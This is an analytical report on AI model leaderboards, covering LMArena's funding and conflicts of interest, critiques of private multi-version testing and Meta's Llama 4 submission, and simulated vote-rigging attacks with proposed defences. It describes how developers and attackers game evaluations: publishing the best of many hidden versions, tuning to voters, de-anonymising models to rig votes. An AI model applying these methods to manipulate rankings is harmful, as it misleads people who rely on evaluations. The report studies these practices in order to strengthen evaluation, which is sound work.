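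Some of the criticism may change the third round, which will reduce the three teams to two. On 3 November, 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reported that the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names from the users. That would remove the simplest objection to the panels, as long as the websites didn't reveal the companies. A software executive quoted in 서's *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (2026) wants the organisers to measure the model's performance separately from the surrounding service's, and to record exactly which version they tested so that others can repeat the evaluation.

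The ministry is also consulting the three surviving teams about how much each part of the evaluation should count. Contestants can often spot an unworkable test, but these three all scored well below Motif on the outside index, and some of their officials have already argued that benchmarks should count for less. An official from another contestant warned that this would give more weight to the expert review, whose standards outsiders could not examine.

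## LMArena: a leaderboard funded by investors and used by the companies it ranks

LMArena, whose method compar:IA adapted, is run by a company rather than a government. Its conflicts of interest arise because the AI developers competing for places on its leaderboard also pay for its services. Outsiders have examined it closely, so its history shows how developers behave once an arena's ranking matters to them.

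### From research project to company

The site opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and for about its first year no company ran it. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran it with a Berkeley laboratory, told users it was funded by gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits (prepaid access to models), with "no strings attached". API credits usually come from companies that sell model access, so the project probably already relied on some of the companies it ranked.

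According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the project became a company in April 2025. Its founders are two postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, who had advised them. Investors have since put in $450 million:

| Round | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
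| May 2025 | $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments | $600 million | No paid product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | Felicis, UC Investments | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

*LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (Bort, 2026) reports the first valuation, and *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) reports the latest, $3.1 billion. Venture funds often hold shares in several AI companies. ISO's rules for a Type A inspection body cover common ownership, so a proper statement of interests would list any ranked developers in which LMArena's investors also hold shares.

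The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service LMArena launched in September 2025 that sells detailed analysis of how a model performs with the site's users. The buyers are AI developers and other businesses, including, according to Felicis, "the world's leading model developers." The customers described by the company and the press include no governments. The closest link to the state is UC Investments, which manages money for the University of California, a public institution.

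LMArena's services include help with improving models. In its January announcement, LMArena said that AI labs needed feedback on how to improve their models and wanted, among other things, "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data". Angelopoulos has said that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which organise human feedback for training. A developer can therefore pay LMArena for advice on making a model that users prefer, and LMArena then ranks that model by user preference.

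LMArena charges by usage, so it earns more when labs run more tests. To stay within the accountants' limit on fees from a single client, it would have to earn most of its revenue from businesses other than frontier developers. The Next Web does not report what share of LMArena's revenue comes from those developers.

Even so, LMArena said in its October funding announcement, as reported by IT之家, that the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was taking on the job. At the same time, it launched an alignment ranking that measures whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Checking for these behaviors is much closer to auditing than asking users to vote between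 two answers, so it matters more who funds LMArena.

### A critique by a competitor on the board

The most detailed outside study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the same month that LMArena became a company. It draws on about two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most came from files the arena had published. The team added the leaderboard's update history, about 197,000 conversations the arena had sent to one developer's models, and 5,800 battles the team collected automatically from the live site.

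That developer was Cohere, a Canadian company with models on the leaderboard. Eight of the thirteen authors worked there, a ninth worked at the Allen Institute for AI, whose models the arena also ranks, and the others came from universities. The paper discloses Cohere's entries. By its account, the study began after Cohere staff noticed in 2024 that one of their open-weight models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones. They asked the organisers why, and learned in the discussions that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model.

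Cohere would gain from rules that held back larger rivals, so its recommendations deserve some suspicion. But its position gave the team data that a university could not have obtained, and much of the evidence comes from the arena's own files. LMArena publicly disputed several of the numbers, though on some of them the two sides disagreed less than their statements suggested.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

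A developer can test an unreleased model on the site under a codename. Users vote on its answers without learning who made it, and LMArena shares the result privately with the developer. The score becomes public only if the company releases that model. LMArena tells users that a model must pass "the company's criteria for public release" as well as the arena's own requirements, so a developer can drop a version that scores poorly without its score becoming public.

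Singh and colleagues identified these hidden entries by asking anonymous models who had made them. The method is imperfect because models sometimes name the wrong maker, so the team attributed a model only when its answers were consistent. From January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google on the main arena, plus another 16 from Meta on the arena for models that read images. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Those three months led up to Meta's release of Llama 4, so Meta probably looks more unusual in this count than it would over a full year.

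*The Leaderboard Illusion* calls this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that every developer could use them, and that large labs test more models because they build more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

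Both sides are partly right. The 2024 rules do describe anonymous tests, private results and removal afterwards. They don't say that one company may run dozens of versions in parallel, so a developer that didn't know it could enter 27 versions would have entered one. LMArena promised to add a sentence about this. Cohere's nine tests are poor evidence that access had always been equal, because Cohere says it had never tested privately before it began the experiments for this study.

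### Why the best of many scores is too high

Choosing the best score exaggerates quality even when all the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and each test is wrong by ten points, up or down with equal chance. One test gives 1190 or 1210, which averages out to 1200. If the developer enters two copies and publishes the better result, it publishes 1190 only when both tests come out low, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it publishes 1210, so the average published score is 1205. With three copies the average is 1207.5, and with ten it is almost exactly 1210.

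Real errors follow a bell curve, so the best result keeps rising slowly as the number of copies grows. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 13 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14. LMArena's estimate for 50 versions and 3,000 votes was close, at 11 points.

Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains, but LMArena is right to criticize those figures. They came from a simulation in which the team chose the spread of scores, so they can't show how large the effect was on the real site. They are also inconsistent, since one passage in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another gives about 50 points from twenty, though more versions should produce a larger gain.

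The team got better evidence from an experiment on the real arena, where it entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organisers that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was only statistical noise. But a company allowed to keep the higher score would have gained four places from that noise.

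LMArena's stronger defence was that the error shrinks as new users vote on the released model. How fast it shrinks depends on whether LMArena keeps the earlier, private votes. If 3,000 private votes carry a 13-point bias and LMArena pools them with 2,000 new ones, a bias of about eight points remains. If it discards the private votes, the bias disappears at once, but the score is less precise until more votes arrive.

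Chance is only part of the advantage, because versions of a model usually differ. Cohere also entered two versions of a larger model, both rated highly in its own tests, and they scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it was probably real. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing. Its team wrote on X, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that helping models optimise for people's preferences was "a positive thing". That is reasonable for a company choosing which version to sell, but less so for a ranking that readers use to compare companies, since one firm's place may reflect 27 attempts and another's only one.

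### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and pointed to a high position on LMArena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the ranked model was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, which stood second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena disclosed that Meta had tuned this version to appeal to human voters. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done so well in the votes.

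The votes may have been genuine, and the ranking correctly recorded people's preference for that model's answers, but it was not the model Meta had released. More votes would not have fixed this, because they would also have been votes on the wrong model.

LMSYS's 2024 rules already limited the public leaderboard to models that other people could use, so enforcement seems to have failed as much as the rules did. An operator that accesses a model through the developer's servers has to rely largely on the developer to say which version is answering.

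### Unequal shares of votes and data

In each battle, the user's question goes to the servers of the companies whose models are competing, so a company whose models appear more often collects more questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs. These shares count appearances, so two companies may have received the same question.

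The site showed some models far more than others. On their busiest days, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, against 3.3% for Reka's. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that its policy said so. This is sensible for a website that wants people to return, but it conflicts with the pairing method Chiang and colleagues designed to reduce uncertainty in the ranking.

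The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. LMArena complained that the study put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But the study counts two groups separately. Fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the trained parameters, had 8.9%, and open-weight models such as Meta's had 29.7%. Together they had 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

How much arena data a developer gets also depends on who hosts its model. A developer that hosts its own model sees every question the arena sends to it. If another firm hosts the model, the developer has to use public files or ask LMArena for a sample, which under the rules at the time was 20% of the conversations involving its model. Developers also receive more questions when they add private versions. Cohere's share of the arena's questions rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with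 three.

Greater exposure on LMArena would raise Google's or OpenAI's ranking only if the company could use the questions to build a model that voters like better.

### Training on the arena's questions

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model. They kept the amount of training the same and varied only the share of training examples that came from the arena (0, 30 or 70%). They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions drawn from the arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead of human voters, picked the better answer.

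| Share of arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, rising 112%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve. The model had become much better at answering arena questions in a way the judge liked, without becoming more knowledgeable by this measure. Most of the gain came from the first 30%, so a company wouldn't need to devote its whole training run to the arena.

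LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the 112% figure doesn't support firm conclusions about the live ranking. This is fair, because although ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's, that correlation was measured on models built for general use. It could be weaker for models trained on arena data, especially if they learned the judge's preferences better than people's. The experiment shows that arena data can help a lot on similar questions, but not how many places a leading model would climb.

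Some questions also recur. Of the questions users sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Most questions are still new, but one month's questions give a good indication of the next month's subjects and styles. A developer with a fifth of the month's questions can predict them better than one with a few hundred.

### Models that stopped appearing

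Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the organisers officially listed only 47 as retired. An arena has to retire old models, or its newest ones would collect votes too slowly. Singh and colleagues objected that the organisers did this without telling the developers, and that open models were affected more. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones had been retired, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The difference is modest, and it could reflect age or weak scores as well as bias.

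Retiring a model can still distort the ranking if the questions change afterwards. The paper's simulation had four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second, so D should have climbed when the mix shifted towards the second kind. If the arena had already withdrawn D, its old defeats still counted and it could not compete on the new tasks. This also changed the order of the other models, because the formula fits all the scores together.

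This example was constructed to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how much the real ranking was affected. The real mix of questions did change, with English falling from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. The paper also warns that groups of models with no opponents in common can't be ranked against each other reliably, but it doesn't show that the site had such groups.

### What LMArena changed

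The company accepted part of the criticism. In rules dated 27 May 2025, LMArena stated that developers could test several versions at once. If a company had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. It promised to publish a list of retired models from June and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July.

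Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 version of its rules, went further. It marks any score as "preliminary" if the votes predate the model's release, however many versions the company had tested. A developer that wants its score published at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and LMArena will remove the model if the two turn out to differ. This requirement directly addresses what Meta did, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing the difference.

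Singh and colleagues had asked for five changes, and LMArena hasn't made the two most important. Developers may still withhold the scores of versions they don't release, and may test as many versions as the site has capacity for. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Up to 80% of battles can therefore include an unreleased model, so volunteers may spend most of their time helping companies develop products.

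Some of the later changes made checking harder. The 2026 rules require at least 1,000 votes before a score appears, down from the usual 3,000 in 2025. At 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies of a model would score about 22 points too high, compared with 13 at 3,000 votes, until new votes corrected it. The 2026 rules also omit the promise to publish every leaderboard vote. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it appeared online in October 2026, says the company releases "a fraction" of its data and shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models. In January LMArena reported 50 million votes since its first funding round and 145,000 published battle records, or about 0.3%. Compar:IA, by contrast, publishes nearly all of its conversations.

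### Commercial funding or the arena format

Almost everything Singh and colleagues documented happened before the company existed, and all of it before the company had a product to sell, so venture capital can't be what corrupted the academic project. Meta tested its 27 versions on a site that depended on gifts and credits. The site's operators had little money, wanted the newest models, and needed the large labs to supply them. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems built up through one concession after another.

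Commercial funding has made those concessions harder to withdraw. LMArena once ran private tests as a favour to developers, and now it sells something close to them. A strict limit of three versions per company would probably reduce LMArena's revenue. So would requiring every score to be published, since labs would hesitate to test anything that might embarrass them. No evidence shows that paying customers receive better scores. The conflict of interest is in the choice of rules, which LMArena can set to favour its customers as a group without altering any votes.

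A public arena can avoid most of this fairly easily. Because compar:IA buys models already on sale, a developer can't enter 27 secret versions and publish the best. The French team also sells no evaluation service to the companies it ranks, so it loses nothing by refusing them favours.

Tuning to the voters is a different problem, because any arena with predictable voters gives developers a reason to do it. Compar:IA's open data gives every developer the same access, which removes the unfairness Cohere complained about, but it also lets every developer tune to compar:IA's voters. The dataset is already large enough for this. The Cohere model that gained the most was trained on no more than about 116,000 arena examples, and compar:IA's January 2026 release held more than three times as many conversation pairs. Despite the licence's limits on training, a company could learn from the questions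 and votes. It could build an automatic judge that imitates French voters, privately test hundreds of versions of its model on that judge, and release only the winner, without the arena's operators knowing.

LMSYS gave this risk as its reason for sharing only 20% of its data in 2024. That protected the test from outsiders, but the largest developers kept collecting questions through their own servers. A better compromise for compar:IA would be to publish each vote promptly, with the names of the two models, and hold back the text of the conversations for about six months. Anyone could then recompute the ranking immediately, and developers would have to tune their models to slightly older tastes. The drawback is that researchers and developers of French-language models would also have to wait for the conversations.

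## Experiments on rigged votes, small samples and voter bias

A government-run arena can avoid LMArena's secret tests and sales pressure, but it still relies on strangers' votes. Some voters may be dishonest, and honest ones may reward a confident mistake or differ from the wider public in age and occupation. Researchers have studied these problems mostly with votes published by Chatbot Arena. Their results also matter for compar:IA, which uses almost the same blind vote and the same formula.

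### How many rigged votes move a model

In January 2025 two teams simulated attacks on a copy of the arena's records, which held about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. Neither team altered the live ranking, and both had warned the arena's organisers months earlier. The attacks work by identifying which model wrote each anonymous answer, which lets an attacker vote for a favourite whenever it appears.

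In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who recognised the chosen model 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed to be present. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 rigged votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to fourth took 322, and moving it to first took 3,127. The team says a one-place move takes fewer than 1,000 votes, which is true of most of its results but not all. Pushing down a model that already had 77,509 votes took 3,125.

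Most of the work was finding battles that included the target model. In an arena of 129 models, any one model appears in about one battle in 65, so the 696 votes required about 45,000 conversations. With 35 models, as in Denmark, a model would appear in about one battle in 18, and with ten models, in one in five. A small country that shortens its list of models to get precise scores from few votes would therefore also make its arena easier to rig.

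Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by rigging votes in battles between other models as well as its own, because the formula fits all the scores together. With 20,000 rigged votes, this approach raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only the favoured model's own battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gains by only about one place. These models started around 92nd, so the result doesn't mean that 20,000 votes would take a model from eleventh to first.

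*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, closer in size to the French arena. Fewer than 2,000 rigged votes, or 2% of the total, were enough to move many models up two or three places. With 10,000, some models rose as many as 20 places. The number of votes an attacker needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the arena. If the same proportion held elsewhere, a gain of two or three places would take about 2,900 rigged votes in compar:IA, whose June ranking used about 146,600 comparisons, and nine in a Danish ranking based on 450 votes.

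All three studies are simulations, and none reports a real attack. They mostly assume that the attacker has already got past the site's security. Chatbot Arena's operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempted attacks, but a careful attacker would be hard to notice.

### Defences for a site without user accounts

Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the cost of an attack on an undefended arena at $440, nearly all of it for preparation. Chatbot Arena has always had some defences, and two of its leaders, Angelopoulos and Chiang, helped write the paper. The studies' proposals differ in how well they would suit compar:IA, which has only short-term session identifiers:

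| Defence | Effect in the studies | Use without accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Login through an email, phone or social media account | Makes each extra identity cost money, but may change who takes part | Not possible |
| Daily limits on votes | Forces attackers to spread votes over many identities | Possible by network address |
| Bot detection and puzzles that are hard for software | Adds a small cost to every action | Possible |
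| Rejecting or discounting repeated questions | Adds about $2.20 to every action | Possible |
| Statistical tests of each user's votes | Catches crude attackers and misses those who imitate ordinary voters | Possible only within one session |
| Publishing slightly altered scores | Exposes some imitators, but makes the public ranking less accurate | Conflicts with open vote data |
| Discarding votes that contradict a wide gap in scores | Cuts a gain of about ten places to six or seven | Possible, but also removes honest upsets |

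The rule on repeated questions looks the most useful of the options that need no login. Under it, moving a model from second to first would cost about $99,000 instead of $440, at $2.20 for each of 45,000 conversations. But the estimate assumes an outsider who has to work out how to recognise the model anew for each question. A developer, which has the most to gain, knows its own model much better and might pay far less.

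Limits by network address would be a particular problem for compar:IA because schools are among its main users, and a whole school may share one address. A limit strict enough to stop an attacker could lock out a class after its first few votes. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting. Most conversations on compar:IA end without a vote, so a strict rule would annoy many honest visitors.

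Researchers can search the French files for sudden bursts of votes or clusters of similar questions, but attackers can use the same files to plan. In a smaller test by Min and colleagues, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, attackers with the full voting record gained five places on average, while those with only the public scores gained three. That two-place difference is tolerable in exchange for letting anyone recompute the ranking, especially when other defences make votes harder to rig.

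Termignon and colleagues leave open the possibility of optional accounts, as long as people can still use the site without one. The team could then publish a second ranking based only on votes from signed-in users. If a model ranked fifth among all voters and 30th among signed-in ones, the gap would justify an investigation. It wouldn't prove fraud, because the two groups might have different tastes.

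Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no defence can stop someone who pays a crowd of real people to vote. The realistic aim is to make rigging cost more than a higher place is worth. For a public arena, that value depends partly on how officials use the ranking. Rising a few places on an educational website may not be worth $99,000 to anyone, but it easily could be if a ministry used the ranking to choose a supplier.

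### Honest votes on a skewed set of questions or models

Fleisig and colleagues also found ways to shift a ranking using only honest votes. Some models rose 15 places when the researchers added real votes on questions in a language those models handled well, and as few as 500 extra votes made a difference. Rankings can also shift by accident, for example when thousands of pupils do the same exercise. The team recommends sorting questions into groups and giving each group a fixed weight, so that a large number of similar questions cannot dominate the ranking. Compar:IA could do this without knowing anything about its voters, because it already labels conversations by topic.

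Rankings also depend on which models are included. Adding ten copies of a suitable rival raised some models by up to 15 places, in one case from 19th to fourth. Outsiders can't do this on compar:IA because its team chooses the models, but the team's ordinary choices have a similar, weaker effect. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one developer's whole family of models from the real data, others moved by as much as four places relative to one another. Some of that movement was noise, since removing the same number of votes at random also changed the ranking. For 38% of models, however, the presence or absence of a single other model had a larger effect than random removal.

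This gives governments another reason to follow a written rule on admitting models. If officials left out a strong American model, the national champion would have one less rival, and the order of the remaining models might also change. Weighting votes differently reduced the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Reweighting is therefore only a partial remedy, and fixing the list of models in advance would be simpler.

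### Rankings that depend on a handful of votes

A ranking can be fragile even when nobody rigs the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the winner. Trying every combination would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores exactly. Any change this finds is real, but the method may miss others.

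In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Deleting three changed the membership of the top five. The results for other collections varied widely:

| Collection | Votes or games deleted to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
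| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two decisive votes were upsets in which one of the leading models lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a result affects a score in proportion to how surprising it is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win raises its score with a weight of 0.05, while a loss lowers it with a weight of 0.95, which is 19 times as large. One visitor who misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button can therefore cancel out 19 wins over the same opponent.

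The headline number is still less alarming than it sounds. The researchers deleted the two votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and deleting two at random would almost never change it. The top models were also practically tied, so a proper margin of error would already have shown that their order was unreliable. Nobody concludes from the basketball result that basketball scores are meaningless, and the same reasoning applies here.

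MT-bench had the most stable ranking of the chatbot collections. Jenny Huang and colleagues think this is because it has 80 carefully written questions and, in its human version, expert judges. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench has only six models, and a wide gap between first and second place would make any ranking hard to overturn, whoever the judges were. Testing the explanation would require experts and ordinary visitors to compare the same closely matched models.

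Compar:IA's first place in June was less fragile than Chatbot Arena's, but still not secure. By a rough calculation, deleting about 65 losses to much weaker models, about 0.04% of the comparisons behind the ranking, would have moved Mistral Medium 3.1 from second place to first. Grouping models of similar strength into tiers would be more honest than giving each a separate place, and the statistical framework of Ameli and colleagues includes a way to do this.

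### The same votes under different formulas

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan tested how much the choice of rating system matters. Their paper, *Ranking Unraveled*, compares the Bradley–Terry model with three alternatives. Elo updates the scores after each match, so the order of the matches affects the results. Glicko adds a measure of uncertainty to each score. The Markov chain method ranks models by how much time imaginary walkers spend at each one as they move from model to model, usually towards the winner.

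The team used one very uneven set of votes and one balanced set. The uneven set came from Chatbot Arena, with 244,978 match-ups among 57 models, each of which had between 954 and 30,416 matches. The balanced set had 11 models with just over 500 matches each. Each system learned its scores from three quarters of the data and then predicted the results in the rest:

| System | Prediction score, uneven data | Prediction score, balanced data | Three-way orders kept, uneven data |
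|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 68% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 57% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 77% |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 | 51% |

The last column shows how often the final ranking kept the order A, B, C when A usually beat B and B usually beat C. The choice of rating system hardly matters on balanced data. On uneven data, Elo predicted best, but the team advises against it because its rankings changed with its settings. Two runs that each averaged 10,000 random orderings of the same matches still ranked two models in opposite orders. The team recommends Glicko for large, uneven collections and Bradley–Terry for balanced ones.

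That advice would count against compar:IA, where some models have appeared far more often than others. But the evidence against Bradley–Terry is a little odd. The paper reports that the formula overrated GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Yet standard Bradley–Terry scores always reproduce each model's total wins in the data used to fit them. If the remaining quarter of the data was a random sample, the prediction for GPT-4 Turbo should have been close there too. The error may therefore come from how the team handled ties or split the data, so it isn't a strong reason to abandon the formula.

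The worry about new models is better founded. The University of Michigan warns that Bradley–Terry can make a new model look stronger than the evidence warrants, because it counts a few lucky wins in full. Glicko addresses this by tracking uncertainty, but an arena that uses Bradley–Terry can get most of the benefit by showing margins of error and requiring a minimum number of votes.

On the uneven data, the Glicko and Bradley–Terry rankings correlated at 0.81, close to the 0.79 between the French ranking and LMArena's overall board. The figures cover different models, so the comparison is loose, but changing the formula seems to reorder models about as much as changing the country and the voters. Before announcing a winner, an arena should check whether the same model wins under another reasonable formula.

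### What voters reward

More votes and better formulas don't help if voters consistently reward the wrong things. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats votes as evidence of accuracy.

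Hosking and colleagues also found in 2024 that people rating answers give too little weight to factual errors and are influenced by an assertive tone. Li and colleagues found the same year that people favour answers that share their own position and are less sensitive to mistakes than advanced language models are. Termignon and colleagues say that flattery probably influences French votes too, as does a tendency to judge an answer by its opening lines. Much of this research used older models that made fairly obvious mistakes. Current models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are probably harder for an ordinary visitor to spot.

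Chatbot Arena's operators began correcting for style in August 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high while Claude ranked lower than many users expected. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the rankings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added corrections for emoji count and for tone, which was rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

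Arena acknowledges that the tone correction is based only on observation, so it may penalise answers that are both friendlier and better. Style corrections don't protect against rigging. Min and colleagues still raised models by about four places when they attacked a version of the ranking that corrected for length.

An arena could measure the effect of style with an experiment. In a small share of conversations, the site would show two versions of one answer, with the same facts but different formatting or tone. After 1,000 such votes, the operator would know to within about three percentage points how often people chose the friendlier version. Other pairs could differ by one planted factual error, to measure how often visitors notice. The site would have to tell visitors that it runs such tests, correct the error afterwards, and leave these votes out of the ranking. A public arena has a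 good reason to run these tests, since showing that people miss errors would also serve compar:IA's aim of teaching the public about AI.

### How preferences differ by age

The best evidence on who votes comes from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes Prolific's HUMAINE project, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The company recruited them in 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then judged them on four qualities and overall. The team weighted the results to match census figures.

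Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best-liked model. Below the top, rankings depended on whom the team asked. A model's rank within a single age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences are due to chance, since models in the middle of the table were close together. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the differences were about twice as large for age as for politics or ethnicity.

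One of the clearest examples was Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with older people.

HUMAINE's results for Magistral may help explain compar:IA's first ranking. Magistral was in the leading group among American and British voters, who had no patriotic reason to like it. It ranked second for how smoothly it conversed but only seventh for reasoning and performing tasks, which fits the view that people enjoy how Mistral's models write. Magistral was also popular with young voters, so compar:IA's many school users may have helped Mistral Medium 3.1. That is only a guess, because Magistral is a different model and HUMAINE included no French participants and nobody under 18.

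Participants called 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety a tie, but only 10% of comparisons overall. An ordinary chat about cooking or sport gives people little evidence of whether a model is safe, so an open arena can't serve as a safety test even with a well-chosen sample of voters.

Prolific sells access to carefully recruited participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they matter. It has published the dataset, so others can check the result. The sample had no quotas for sex, education or income, and people who sign up for paid online studies may differ from those who don't. It is still far more informative than a sample of anonymous website visitors, because Petrova and colleagues can at least identify which groups disagree.

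### When the mix of voters changes

A ranking can reverse even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B among students and 40% among professionals. If students cast a share s of all votes, A's overall result is:

A's share = 60% × s + 40% × (1 − s)

When 70% of voters are students, A gets 42 + 12 = 54% of the vote and ranks above B. When 30% are students, A gets 18 + 28 = 46% and ranks below B. On the chess-style scale, A goes from 28 points ahead to 28 points behind. The order flips at 50% students.

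Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. After 100,000 votes the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points, but the arena would still report 54%, even if professionals greatly outnumber students in the population it is meant to describe. A large school programme could change the score by itself. If compar:IA had 149,000 votes, 30% of them from students, and a course added 150,000 more, the students' share would rise to 65%. Model A's score would rise from 46% to 53%, and readers would probably assume that the model had improved.

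The operator can correct for this when each vote is labelled with the voter's group, by calculating the two groups' results separately and combining them in proportion to their shares of the target population. If students make up 10% of that population, A's corrected share is 6 + 36 = 42%, whatever the mix of visitors. South Korea's ministry could make a similar correction for its citizen panel because it knew the members' ages. Compar:IA doesn't collect such information. Votes alone can't distinguish the example above from a public in which 54% of students and 54% of professionals preferred A, because the overall result is 54% in both cases.

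Termignon and colleagues are considering asking visitors optional questions about their broad user category and familiarity with AI, and creating separate arenas for professions with selected participants. Even asking just whether a visitor is using the site for a class would remove much of the uncertainty about schools. However, visitors who skip the question may vote differently from those who answer, so the correction would be incomplete.

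The French government could check whether the mix of visitors to its website affects the ranking by recruiting a panel, matched to the adult population, to compare the ten leading models. The panel could be much smaller than HUMAINE's, which paid £9 an hour for sessions of about 15 minutes, so its roughly 24,000 comparisons cost around £54,000 in participants' pay. If the panel's ranking roughly matches the website's, the mix of visitors probably matters little for those models.

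## The US government's tests of Chinese models

A government can avoid the problems with voting by testing models itself on tasks with known answers. The United States does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its tests were much better suited to measuring capability than an arena's votes, but critics still dismissed them as propaganda, partly because of how the government presented them.

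### From safety institute to national champion

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which wrote guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models. It also worked with its British counterpart to test a model before the model's release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025.

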